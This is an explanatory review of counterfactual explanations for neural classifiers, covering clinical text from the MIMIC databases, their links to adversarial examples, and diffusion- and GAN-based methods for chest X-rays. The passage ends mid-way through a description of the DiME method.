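# Counterfactual explanations for neural classifiers and their use on clinical text

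## Counterfactual explanations and clinical text classifiers

A counterfactual explanation explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by showing a slightly changed version of the input for which the model makes a different prediction.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to analyze the notes doctors write when patients arrive. An 81-year-old woman comes in with pneumonia, and the admitting doctor records a blood pressure of 84/50, new confusion, long-standing kidney disease and an order not to resuscitate. The model estimates her risk of dying in hospital at 72% and flags her as high-risk. A clinician asks what would have had to be different for the model not to flag her. One possible answer is the same note with only the blood pressure changed, to 118/70, which lowers the model's estimate to 44%.

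The model in this invented case is a classifier, which assigns an input to one of several classes, here "dies in hospital" and "survives". Most classifiers compute a probability for each class and then use a cut-off to choose the class. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the class switches. With a cut-off of 50%, the woman's real note and the edited note lie on opposite sides of the boundary.

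The choice of cut-off can change many of a classifier's predictions. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, had Qwen3-8B, a language model with downloadable weights, predict which cancer patients would die within 90 days of leaving hospital. Their risk score was the probability the model gave to the answer meaning death. At a cut-off of 0.5, one wording of the prompt led the model to predict death for 69% of patients on average, although about 16% died. A second wording reduced this to 36%. Zhan and colleagues then kept the second wording and fitted a separate cut-off for each type of cancer, which raised average accuracy from 75.1% to 86.5% without changing any scores. Moving the cut-off moves the decision boundary, so it can also change the answer to the clinician's question. For example, at a cut-off of 80%, the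 hospital's model would never have flagged the woman.

One more term comes up constantly. A neural network converts its input into numbers and computes the probability from them through a long chain of mostly smooth functions. For each of those numbers one can therefore work out how fast the probability would rise or fall if the number went up a little. The list of these rates is the gradient, and it gives the direction in which a small change to the input lowers the predicted risk fastest. (Words do not come in small changes, which is a large part of why text is harder than images.)

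### The nearest input with a different prediction

Write x for the original input, f for the classifier and y′ for the prediction that one wants to see instead. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, define the counterfactual x′ as the solution to this problem:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

The distance function d measures how different two inputs are. The explanation x′ is the input nearest to the original x among all those that get the other prediction. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) states that, in the two-class case, all inputs closer to x than x′ therefore keep the original label. This is not guaranteed if the search stops at an x′ that may not be the nearest.

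The standard starting point for actually finding x′ is the penalised form that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*:

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is now a score rather than a class, and y′ is a target score, such as a risk of 0.5. The first term is the squared gap between the changed input's score and the target. The second term penalises distance from the original input. The number λ sets how much the first term counts relative to the second. When λ is small, the total is lowest when the input barely changes, so the procedure solves for x′, raises λ, and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. The same optimisation software that trains a classifier by adjusting its weights on fixed data can run this search, which adjusts the input while the weights stay fixed.

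Many later papers attach λ to the distance term instead, including *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023). A large λ then favors counterfactuals close to the original, the reverse of its effect in the 2017 formula.

The choice of distance does a lot of the work. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race, and asked what would give each student an average predicted score. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With plain squared differences as the distance, and race held to its two permitted values, the search proposed a grade average of 8.4, which no student has. Grade averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so changing them looked cheap. Wachter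 and colleagues then switched to

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where k runs over the features and MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how widely its values usually spread. The same student's counterfactual now kept the grade average at 2.7 and put the exam score at 34.9. A sum of absolute differences also tends to leave most features untouched, which keeps the explanation short. In a second test, on a diabetes-risk classifier with eight inputs, a typical result was that one woman would have scored 0.51 had her two-hour insulin level been 154.3.

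Clinical notes have no equally obvious formula for measuring the size of a change. It is hard to say whether changing a blood pressure from 84/50 to 118/70 is a bigger change than deleting the word "confused", and counting the changed words doesn't answer the question.

### Four criteria

Researchers judge counterfactuals mainly by four criteria. Validity means that the changed input receives the intended prediction, and the flip rate is the share of inputs in a set for which this happens. Minimality is how little the changed input differs from the original under a stated distance measure. Plausibility is whether the changed input could occur in reality, such as a note that a clinician might have written. Faithfulness is whether the explanation reflects what the classifier used, and not only what people find convincing.

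Validity is easy to measure by running the classifier on the changed input and checking its prediction. Minimality is usually divided, as in the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025), into proximity (how far the input moved) and sparsity (how many features changed). Plausibility needs some outside standard. The benchmark *CEL* (2026), for instance, uses a separate statistical model of the data to estimate how probable the changed input is. Faithfulness is harder to measure. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for treating it as a matter of degree, because a yes-or-no standard may be impossible to meet in practice.

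A valid counterfactual changes the classifier's prediction, but it may not be faithful, that is, it may not show what the classifier relied on. A high flip rate therefore does not establish faithfulness. Altmeyer and colleagues demonstrated this by training a classifier on handwritten digits and using three methods to turn the same 9 into a 7. All three results were valid, and the classifier was very confident in each. One was almost indistinguishable from the original 9. Another resembled an adversarial example, an input altered in a way that people would not notice or find relevant. Only the third looked much like a 7, partly because its method used a second model that had learned what digits look like, so it is unclear how much of the resemblance reflects the classifier.

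Good scores on the computable criteria also don't mean that people will like the explanation. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and compared the ratings with seven automatic metrics, including sparsity and proximity. The correlations were mostly weak and varied across datasets, and combining more metrics did not reliably improve the match with the ratings. With at most 30 explanations per dataset, the study could be expected to detect only strong relationships. The raters were also members of the public looking at tables, so the study doesn't show how doctors would judge edited notes.

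### Attribution scores the words that are there

Feature attribution, the more familiar family of methods, scores each part of an input for its influence on the prediction. A saliency map typically uses the gradient to highlight the pixels or words to which the output is most sensitive. LIME makes many small variations of the input, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses, and takes the scores from that model. SHAP divides the prediction among the features according to how much each one adds, on average, when it joins different combinations of the others.

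Any of the three, run on the woman's note, might give "84/50" a high score. That is useful, but the score would not show the clinician which blood pressure would have changed the classifier's output, or whether changing blood pressure alone would have been enough. A counterfactual gives a specific alternative that anyone with access to the classifier can check. McAleese and Keane also doubt that a simple linear model can approximate a language model with millions of parameters. Wachter and colleagues showed that such local approximations can give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance even when there is only one variable. For clinical text in particular, Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, object that highlighting shows which words influenced the model but not which concept the model drew from them.

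Attribution, however, has the advantage of scoring every word in the note, whereas a single counterfactual shows only one way across the decision boundary. The two methods serve different purposes, and *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026), a review of about 409 brain-imaging studies, accordingly lists counterfactuals as a separate category.

### Three things called "counterfactual"

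The word causes real confusion in medicine, because researchers use it for three different things.

A counterfactual explanation starts from the prediction. One fixes the outcome that one wants and searches for whatever change produces it.

In a preset edit, the tester chooses a change in advance, such as replacing "woman" with "man" throughout a note or deleting the mention of kidney disease, and then measures how far the prediction moves. No movement is also a result. Work on fairness often takes this form. Wachter and colleagues contrast their own method with a definition by Kusner and colleagues, under which a decision is fair only if it stays the same when the person's race or sex is different. Testing a particular attribute requires a preset edit, because a search for the smallest change that flips the prediction may never touch that attribute.

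The third is a causal claim about the patient: had her blood pressure been higher, she would have lived. Neither of the other two supports it. For example, deleting the order not to resuscitate from the note could well lower the predicted risk, because patients with such orders die more often, but cancelling the order would do nothing for her pneumonia. Wachter and colleagues were explicit that their explanations describe what a model's output depends on, which need not match how the world works, and that producing them does not require a causal model. They added that counterfactuals from an accurate causal model might one day help doctors choose a treatment. That would be a different and much harder project, but a clinician who reads "with a blood pressure of 118/70 the risk would be 44%" could easily mistake the sentence for a prediction of what changing the patient's blood pressure would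 do.

### The notes, the tasks and the MIMIC databases

Three kinds of clinical text matter most here. An admission note records what doctors know when the patient arrives: the main complaint, history, current medication and physical examination. A discharge summary, written at the end of the stay, is a long narrative of why the patient came, what happened and what should follow. A radiology report is a radiologist's account of a scan. For a chest X-ray, its sections are typically indication, comparison, findings and impression.

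Nearly all the public research uses one family of databases, MIMIC, which holds records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016) covers more than 40,000 intensive-care patients from 2001 to 2012 and includes progress notes, discharge summaries and imaging reports. Its successor, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), covers 364,627 patients seen between 2008 and 2022, many of them only in the emergency department. The free text for MIMIC-IV is released separately in *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), which contains 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports. *MIMIC-CXR Database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2024) pairs 377,110 chest X-ray images with their reports.

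MIMIC-IV-Note contains no admission notes. *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* (van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2021) addressed the same shortage of public admission notes by cutting MIMIC-III discharge summaries down to the sections that doctors would have had on arrival. The resulting dataset has 48,745 notes of about 400 words each and four prediction tasks: death during the stay (about one case in ten), length of stay (four bands, from under three days to more than two weeks), diagnoses (1,266 possible codes) and procedures (711 codes). *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark for language models, uses 1,000 of the dataset's test cases.

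Even the shortened notes sometimes contained phrases such as "patient deceased", which van Aken and colleagues had to filter out. Full discharge summaries are a bigger problem because they state the outcome, so *Three-level Hierarchical Transformer Networks for Long-sequence and Multiple Clinical Documents Classification* (2021) excludes them when predicting in-hospital death. Such text affects explanations as well as accuracy, since the smallest edit that flips a classifier trained on it might be the removal of "deceased". Discharge summaries are suitable for predicting what happens after discharge. Mu and Chen use them to predict death within 30 days of leaving hospital, which occurred in roughly 1,830 of 49,832 admissions.

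Classifiers for radiology reports usually have a different task, which is to mark the findings a report mentions. The text determines the correct label, so if "small pneumothorax" (air around the lung) is changed to "no pneumothorax", the label changes and the classifier's prediction should change too. Mortality predictions can't be checked this way, because the woman with a blood pressure of 118/70 is hypothetical and has no recorded outcome.

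MIMIC is free, but researchers must complete a course on protecting human subjects and sign a data use agreement before they can access it. Johnson and colleagues also ask them to treat any dataset derived from MIMIC as sensitive and to share it only under the same terms. This presumably applies to collections of edited notes.

The bigger limitation is that all of these records come from one hospital, so a classifier can learn that hospital's documentation habits as well as its medical practice. Mu and Chen list note templates, section headers, separators and repeated boilerplate among the features that can predict an outcome within one dataset but have no clinical meaning. Such a feature is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data without being a sound reason for it.

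## What a changed prediction shows about a classifier

Running the classifier on the pneumonia patient's real note and on the version with a blood pressure of 118/70 shows that changing her blood pressure, with every other word fixed, is enough to move the prediction across a 50% cut-off. We can conclude this without knowing how the classifier works, and it holds as long as the classifier and the cut-off stay the same.

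The conclusion is also narrow. The same edit might not change the prediction for another patient's note. Nor does the result show what the classifier would predict at 105/60 or at 190/110, because its risk estimate need not fall steadily as blood pressure rises. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes a hypothetical lending model that favors applicants with two to four years in their current job over those with five or more. An applicant who learns only that a longer stay would have helped could easily stay five years or more and lose the advantage.

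A changed prediction is even weaker evidence about the disease. Anyone can run a classifier on two versions of a text and see both predictions, but a patient has only one course of illness. As Shmueli, Martens and colleagues explain in *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025), researchers studying a treatment's effect have to estimate the outcome they can't observe, usually as an average over groups.

### A worked example with three findings

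Even a classifier small enough to write down shows how much a single flip can leave out. Suppose a chest-pain classifier uses three findings, each set to 1 if present and 0 if absent: a is a raised level of troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood), b is a change on the electrocardiogram, or ECG, and c is smoking. With invented weights, it computes

score = −2 + 1.5a + 1.5b + 1c

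probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

There are only eight possible patients:

| Troponin (a) | ECG change (b) | Smoking (c) | Score | Probability | Flagged at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.88 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.73 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.38 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.38 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.0 | 0.27 | no |
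| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.0 | 0.12 | no |

The non-smoker with a raised troponin and an ECG change has a probability of 0.73. Removing either finding lowers it to 0.38. Both edits change only one finding, so this patient has two nearest counterfactuals, each involving a different finding. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, defines a counterfactual as a closest input with a different prediction and notes that there may be several.

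A clinician who sees only the ECG edit cannot conclude that the troponin was irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues warn against treating a feature as irrelevant because a counterfactual leaves it unchanged. Their counterfactuals for the law-school classifier changed race for Black students but not for white students, so anyone who looked only at the white students' explanations would have missed that race affected the scores.

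If the patient also smokes, the probability rises to 0.88. Removing either the troponin or the ECG change lowers it to 0.62, and removing smoking lowers it to 0.73, so no single removal flips the prediction. A tester who deletes one finding at a time and records only the predicted class will see no effect, even though all three findings raise the probability and removing any two of them flips the prediction.

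So one-at-a-time tests can miss redundant evidence. Recording the probability as well as the class helps, but doesn't fully solve the problem. If the patient had two more findings, each with a weight of 1.5, the probability would be 0.993, and removing the troponin would lower it only to 0.971. Removing the troponin lowered the non-smoker's probability from 0.73 to 0.38, although its weight was the same. This matters for clinical notes, which often state the same fact several times.

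Redundancy also depends on the cut-off. At 80%, removing any one finding from the smoker's record would be enough to remove the flag.

### Necessary and sufficient evidence

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal and Tan, 2020) borrows distinctions from the theory of actual causation, which concerns the causes of particular events. A feature value is a but-for cause of a prediction if changing it alone changes the prediction. It is an actual cause if the prediction depends on it in at least one setting of the other features. It is sufficient if the prediction stays the same whatever values the other features take.

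For the non-smoker, the troponin and the ECG change are both but-for causes of the prediction. For the smoker, all three findings are actual causes, but none is a but-for cause, because any two are sufficient for the prediction. A counterfactual explanation that changes as little as possible identifies but-for causes, so for the smoker it has to change two findings.

Features of real classifiers rarely meet such definitions fully, so Mothilal and Tan express them as fractions. Necessity is the share of cases, among those with both the feature value and the prediction, in which changing that value alone would change the prediction. Sufficiency is the share of settings of the other features in which the value yields the prediction. If every combination in the table counts equally, the troponin finding has a necessity of 2/3 and a sufficiency of 3/4. Smoking has the same necessity and sufficiency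 despite its smaller weight, because at a 50% cut-off the classifier flags everyone with at least two findings.

Mothilal and Tan used counterfactual searches to test the features that LIME and SHAP had ranked highest. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, changing only one of the top three produced a valid counterfactual less than half the time, and often less than 30% of the time. Changing the features outside the top three almost always worked, no doubt partly because there were 17 of them. They also studied a neural network that uses 222 features to predict whether an emergency patient will be admitted. For all 200 patients tested, the search still found a counterfactual when any one of the top three features was held fixed, because there were so many others it could change.

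One could require an explanation to be both necessary and sufficient. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) defines a complete explanation of an image's classification as a minimal set of pixels that yields the prediction when everything else is masked, and whose removal from the original image changes the prediction. If "absent" is treated as the mask, any two of the smoker's three findings meet this standard, so the stricter definition still leaves three equally good explanations.

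*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses "sufficient" in another sense. It separates necessary reasons, which are present characteristics whose absence would change the decision, from sufficient reasons, which are absent characteristics whose presence would change it. For a patient with only a raised troponin, adding either an ECG change or smoking would produce a flag, but no deletion could. A method that can only delete words therefore cannot find these sufficient reasons.

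Sufficiency in Mothilal and Tan's strict sense can also be impossible. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) shows that this happens in tasks where deleting parts of one input can leave another input with a different label. For example, deleting "no" from "no pneumothorax on the left" leaves "pneumothorax on the left", so even the whole of the shorter report doesn't guarantee its label if words can be added. A weaker test is to delete everything outside the explanation and check whether the prediction stays the same. Some explanation always passes that test, but in certain tasks the explanations that pass carry no information about the classifier.

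### Adversarial examples

Freiesleben uses the same objective for adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations. This objective doesn't account for what a person would notice or consider relevant, so a search can satisfy it with either a meaningful change or a pattern of faint dots. Wachter and colleagues accordingly described one well-known attack on image classifiers as "a counterfactual by a different name".

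Freiesleben also explains why such searches so often produce adversarial examples for images. The training images fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and images of different classes lie far apart. The nearest point with a different prediction is therefore likely to be unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier is unreliable there. The problem is smaller for tables with a few meaningful columns, because classifiers tend to extrapolate better on them and a sparse change usually preserves the relationships between columns.

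Researchers disagree about what separates counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues pointed to the distance function, because attacks tend to spread small changes over many variables, and to realism, because adversarial images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, consider the two formally equivalent and locate the difference in the meaning of what changes. A salary means something to the person who receives the explanation, unlike the brightness of one pixel. According to Freiesleben, they reject realism as a criterion because attacks also work in the physical world, and the choice of distance because a poor distance still yields a counterfactual, only a less relevant one.

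Freiesleben argues that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly. For example, a perfect classifier of handwritten digits has no adversarial examples, but one can still find a counterfactual by searching for the input nearest to a given 3 that it labels as a 9. That input will be a real 9. He adds a smaller difference, which is that an attack still works if it changes the input somewhat more than necessary, but a counterfactual that does so may include changes that had no effect on the prediction. He also disagrees with Browne and Swift, noting that researchers have built attacks on tabular data too, by altering features that experts consider irrelevant.

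The perfect-classifier argument is logically sound, but misclassification can show that an edit is adversarial only when the edited input has a correct label, as a radiology report does. If changing "small pneumothorax" to "tiny pneumothorax" makes a classifier drop the finding, the new prediction is wrong and the edit is adversarial. Freiesleben accepts that some inputs have no true label, and an edited admission note is one of them. For mortality predictions, somebody therefore has to judge whether the edit is clinically relevant, which is close to Browne and Swift's position.

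The overlap extends beyond images. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identified conditions under which popular counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent. They also derived upper limits on the distance between the methods' solutions and checked these limits on several real datasets.

An adversarial edit may accurately reflect the classifier's behavior but be useless to the person asking. Suppose deleting a section header from the woman's note lowered her estimated risk to 44%. A clinician would learn nothing about why she is at risk, but a developer would have found a likely shortcut. Kelly and colleagues argue that when auditing a medical image classifier, an edit need not look like real disease, because an audit should expose medically meaningless changes that produce the prediction "disease".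 Image generators can steer a search away from such meaningless changes.

### Distance and feasibility

Barocas and colleagues object that the word "nearest" hides a choice about how to weigh changes in different features, such as income and length of employment. Most methods base these weights on the spread of the training data. One lender's data might equate a year in the job with $5,000 of income and another's with $10,000, so the two could give the same applicant different explanations. Two hospitals that scaled blood pressure by the spread among their own patients could likewise give the same patient different explanations. Wachter and colleagues had presented their distance measure only as a sensible first choice, to be refined for the subject and the task. That is a fair reply, but someone still has to choose a suitable measure for each task.

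A second objection is that one feature often can't change "with all else fixed". An applicant who raises her income by changing jobs also resets her length of employment, and may be refused again. If she waits for a raise instead, she gains both income and time in the job, so a smaller raise might be enough. Similarly, a patient with normal blood pressure would probably differ in heart rate and alertness too. This is a serious flaw when counterfactuals are used to advise people on what to do. But changing one thing at a time is still a standard experimental way to find out what a classifier responds to, provided nobody mistakes the edited note for a description of a likely patient.

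Barocas and colleagues also worry that if a search favors features people can change, a decision's heavy dependence on race may go unnoticed. Likewise, a search that never alters the woman's age, because she can't become younger, would not show how much being 81 added to her estimated risk. A search meant to explain the classifier should therefore include age.

### Regions without training cases

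Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, ask whether any real case supports a counterfactual. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case of the same class without crossing the decision boundary. An unjustified counterfactual lies in a region with no such case, where the prediction is an accident of how the classifier generalizes beyond its training data. They argue that a physician would find an explanation with no basis in existing medical cases useless and possibly dangerous.

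To see how common such pockets are, Laugel and colleagues sampled points around each test case, out to the nearest correctly classified training case of another class. Depending on the dataset and classifier, between 29% and 81% of the test cases had at least one unjustified counterfactual within that range. Because one stray point is enough for a case to count, these figures make the problem look worse than it is. On a dataset of iris flowers, 41% of the cases were affected, but on average only 0.05% of the sampled counterfactuals were unjustified. The average was a much more worrying 26.6% on criminal recidivism data. They then ran three search methods on the cases with the highest risk of unjustified counterfactuals, and between 63% and 100% of the resulting counterfactuals were justified.

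The chest-pain classifier can't have this problem, because logistic regression divides the inputs into two connected regions. A neural network may divide them into more. An unjustified counterfactual still correctly shows what the classifier does at that point, and an auditor may well want to know about the pocket. Laugel and colleagues also mention ongoing experiments suggesting that adversarial examples satisfy their definition of justification, so requiring justification may not exclude them. Their published tests used only small tables of data, so they don't show how common unjustified counterfactuals are for text.

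### Unstable searches and manipulation

A gradient search lowers the objective step by step and can stop at a low point that isn't the lowest, so a slightly different start may lead to a different result. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, showed that a dishonest developer could exploit this. They trained classifiers on loan and crime data so that, in most of the tests, the counterfactuals for two groups were about equally far from the original inputs, which an auditor would take as a sign of equal treatment. After a small change to one group's inputs, the same searches found counterfactuals 1.8 to 20 times closer for that group. The classifiers were about as accurate as ordinary ones.

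Adding noise to the starting point, searching over fewer features and using a smaller network all weakened the manipulation. These defenses have drawbacks, though. Cutting the network to a quarter of its parameters, for instance, lowered accuracy on the crime data from about 80% to 72%. Slack and colleagues rigged their classifiers, so their results don't show how often an unrigged classifier would mislead an auditor. The results are still a good reason to repeat a search from slightly altered inputs before trusting what it finds.

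### Several counterfactuals instead of one

The usual remedy for non-uniqueness is to show several counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues suggested restarting the search from different random points, but this can return the same answer repeatedly. DiCE, a widely used method that Mothilal and Tan describe and test, searches for n counterfactuals c₁ to cₙ together:

minimise (1/n) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y′) + (λ₁/n) Σ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · diversity(c₁, …, cₙ)

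The first two terms are the usual prediction and distance terms, averaged over the set. The diversity term grows as the counterfactuals become less alike, so subtracting it favors a varied set. For the non-smoker with chest pain, a good set would contain both the troponin edit and the ECG edit, and the clinician would see that the flag depended on each.

Requesting a varied set of counterfactuals has drawbacks. In the hospital-admission study, every counterfactual was valid when Mothilal and Tan requested one per patient, but only 68% were valid when they requested eight. DiCE was also among the methods that Slack and colleagues manipulated. Barocas and colleagues add that a long enough list would reveal the whole model, which a lender has commercial reasons to avoid. This isn't a concern for a hospital auditing its own classifier.

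A short list of counterfactuals cannot be complete when a note contains a lot of redundant evidence. Suppose a note contains ten findings and the classifier flags any patient with at least five. The smallest counterfactual deletes six findings, and there are 210 ways to choose them.

### Evidence about inputs and evidence about mechanisms

A complete list is possible for the chest-pain classifier because the table already contains every input, but the table doesn't show how the classifier arrives at its predictions. A program that counts the findings and flags anyone with two or more would put all eight patients in the same classes as the classifier does. Every valid counterfactual for one would therefore be valid for the other, although the program has no weights. Comparing probabilities would distinguish the two, but no test on inputs and outputs could distinguish the classifier from a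 program that stored its eight probabilities and looked them up.

Wachter and colleagues accept this limit and consider it an advantage for laypeople, who don't have to follow the classifier's internal logic. That logic would be hard to follow even in their small law-school network, which had 941 weights.

A classifier's internal logic matters more when someone wants to predict what it will do with untested inputs. Two text classifiers can agree on every note tested at one hospital and disagree at the next if one responds to the patient's condition and the other to the first hospital's templates. Testing more edited notes may reveal the difference if the tester thinks of the right edits. Testers can also change the network's internal representations while leaving the note unchanged.

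## How counterfactual images are generated

A chest X-ray shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, is a list of 50,176 brightness values. One can search over these values much as Wachter and colleagues searched over exam scores and insulin levels: compute the gradient, move every pixel slightly in the direction that favors the other class, and repeat until the prediction changes. In its simplest form, one step of this search is

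x′ = x − η · sign(∇L)

where L is a loss that is small when the classifier gives the target class a high probability, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and η is the size of the step. The sign function keeps only the direction of each rate, so every pixel becomes lighter or darker by the same small amount.

Small changes in brightness add up across so many pixels. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the score changes by 0.01 for each unit of brightness in a typical pixel. Shifting all 50,176 pixels by 0.004, about one grey level in 256, moves the score by 50,176 × 0.01 × 0.004, or about 2. If the score falls from 1 to −1, the probability falls from 73% to 27%, but no radiologist could tell the two X-rays apart. The search has produced an adversarial example. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026)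 describes this risk.

One remedy is to train the classifier to withstand adversarial attacks, which makes gradient steps on its inputs produce changes people can recognize. But Oueslati and colleagues note that these robust classifiers are often much less accurate, and a hospital that wants to understand the classifier it already uses would get an explanation of a different one.

An early alternative allowed only certain kinds of edits. Goyal and colleagues (2019) replaced a patch of the image with a patch from a similar training image that the classifier put in another class. Every patch comes from a real image, so the edit can't be invisible noise. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) object that methods built on training images often produce either a different image that resembles the original or an unrealistic version of the original.

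Most methods now leave the classifier unchanged and add a generative model trained on many images to produce realistic ones. This model, the editor, generates the changed image, while the classifier supplies the predictions and usually the gradients. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) cites ten papers that take this approach. Most such methods use one of three kinds of editor.

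### Latent Shift

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder E compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called the code, and the decoder D rebuilds the image from the code. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, trained an autoencoder on four collections of chest X-rays, with a code of 4,608 numbers, and used it to explain three existing classifiers. For an X-ray x and a classifier f, their method has three steps:

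1. Encode the X-ray: z = E(x).
2. Work out how the classifier's output for the decoded image changes with each number in the code, and move the code along that gradient: z_λ = z + λ · ∂f(D(z))/∂z.
3. Decode the new code: x′_λ = D(z_λ).

A positive λ raises the prediction and a negative λ lowers it. Decoding a series of λ values gives the frames of a short video in which, for example, an enlarged heart shrinks as the prediction falls.

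The gradient still comes from the classifier, but it now updates the code. The decoder has learned to generate little other than chest X-rays, so a change in the code tends to produce a different heart outline or a clearer lung, and the decoder cannot easily produce a pattern of faint speckles.

Cohen and colleagues choose the lowest λ so that the prediction falls by 30%. A prediction that starts at 95% would still be above a 50% cut-off after this fall, so the last frame is not always a valid counterfactual. Latent Shift computes the gradient only once and follows it in a straight line, whereas an earlier method by Joshi and colleagues keeps changing the latent code until the class changes.

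With a large code, the edits for an enlarged heart were spotty and didn't clearly alter the heart. A smaller code let the method control the heart's size, but with too small a code the decoder lost details such as the ribs. If a classifier relies on a detail that the decoder cannot draw, the counterfactual images won't show it at any value of λ.

Encoding and decoding an X-ray also changes the prediction, even without a shift. On average, this lowered the prediction by 0.12 for X-rays labeled with the finding and by 0.04 for the others. A fair comparison is therefore between the edited image and the decoded image at λ = 0, because comparing the edited image with the original X-ray would attribute this drop to the edit too.

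Cohen and colleagues tested whether the edits depend on the classifier by replacing its weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and comparing heatmaps of the edits before and after. The heatmaps lost their resemblance to the originals faster than those of three gradient-based attribution methods. An editor that drew typical disease regardless of the classifier would have failed this test. However, an edit can depend on the classifier's weights and still show only part of what the classifier used.

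### GANterfactual and StylEx

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator produces images and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones, so the generator has to produce increasingly realistic images. A variant called CycleGAN translates images of one kind into another without needing matched pairs. This is useful in medicine because hospitals rarely have two X-rays of a patient that differ only in the disease.

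Mertes and colleagues adapted CycleGAN to explain a pneumonia classifier. One generator, G, turns X-rays of normal lungs into X-rays with the cloudy areas typical of pneumonia, and a second, F, does the reverse. The two generators learn to minimize

L_GAN + 10 · L_cycle + L_identity + L_classifier

The first term is low when the discriminators classify the translated X-rays as real members of the other class. The cycle term compares x with F(G(x)), so translating an X-ray to the other class and back should return the original. This discourages G from making changes that F couldn't reverse, such as altering the shape of the patient's ribs. The identity term penalizes a generator for altering an X-ray that already belongs to its target class. Mertes and colleagues added the last term, which is the squared difference between the classifier's probabilities for the translated image and complete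 certainty in the other class.

Without that term, the classifier would play no part in training. The generators would learn how the two sets of X-rays differ and produce the same images whichever classifier the hospital used, so the images couldn't explain any particular classifier. Even if the classifier were always right and every translation flipped its prediction, the translation might alter features that the classifier ignores because it can make its prediction from others.

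In a test on 2,972 X-rays, the full method changed the classifier's prediction for 94.68% of the images, compared with 37.75% for an ordinary CycleGAN. The classifier itself was right 91.7% of the time. The full method changed the prediction more often when adding pneumonia to normal lungs (99.77%) than when removing it (87.19%).

Even with the extra term, the discriminators still reward any change that makes an X-ray look more like the other class, whether or not the classifier responds to it. One edit can therefore mix changes that moved the prediction with changes that had no effect on it. The edits are also larger than necessary. Mertes and colleagues aimed for complete certainty because they wanted changes that laypeople could see, and they note that a target such as 49% to 51% would keep the image closer to the decision boundary.

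StylEx (Lang et al., 2021) also uses the classifier when training a GAN. Its generator controls an image through many separate style settings. After training, StylEx varies these settings one at a time and selects those that most change the classifier's probability. People can then see how each selected setting changes the image and give it a name. This separates an explanation into individual attributes, whereas GANterfactual produces a single combined edit.

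### DiME

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, one mixes an image x with random noise ε,

z_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level t rises, and a network learns to predict the noise in the mixture. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

*Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) was the first paper to use a diffusion model to generate counterfactual explanations. Its method, DiME, adds noise to the original image only up to an intermediate level (60 of 200 steps in the paper's tests), which destroys fine detail but keeps the general layout. The diffusion model then redraws the detail while the classifier's gradient steers the image toward the other class.

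The obstacle is that the classifier has only been trained on clean images, so its gradients on noisy ones are unreliable. DiME gets around this by repeating three operations at each noise level:

1. Run the diffusion model from the current noisy image z_t all the way to a clean image x_t, without any steering.
2. Compute a loss on the clean image, and its gradient.
3. Go back to z_t and take a single denoising step to z_{t−1}, shifted against the gradient.

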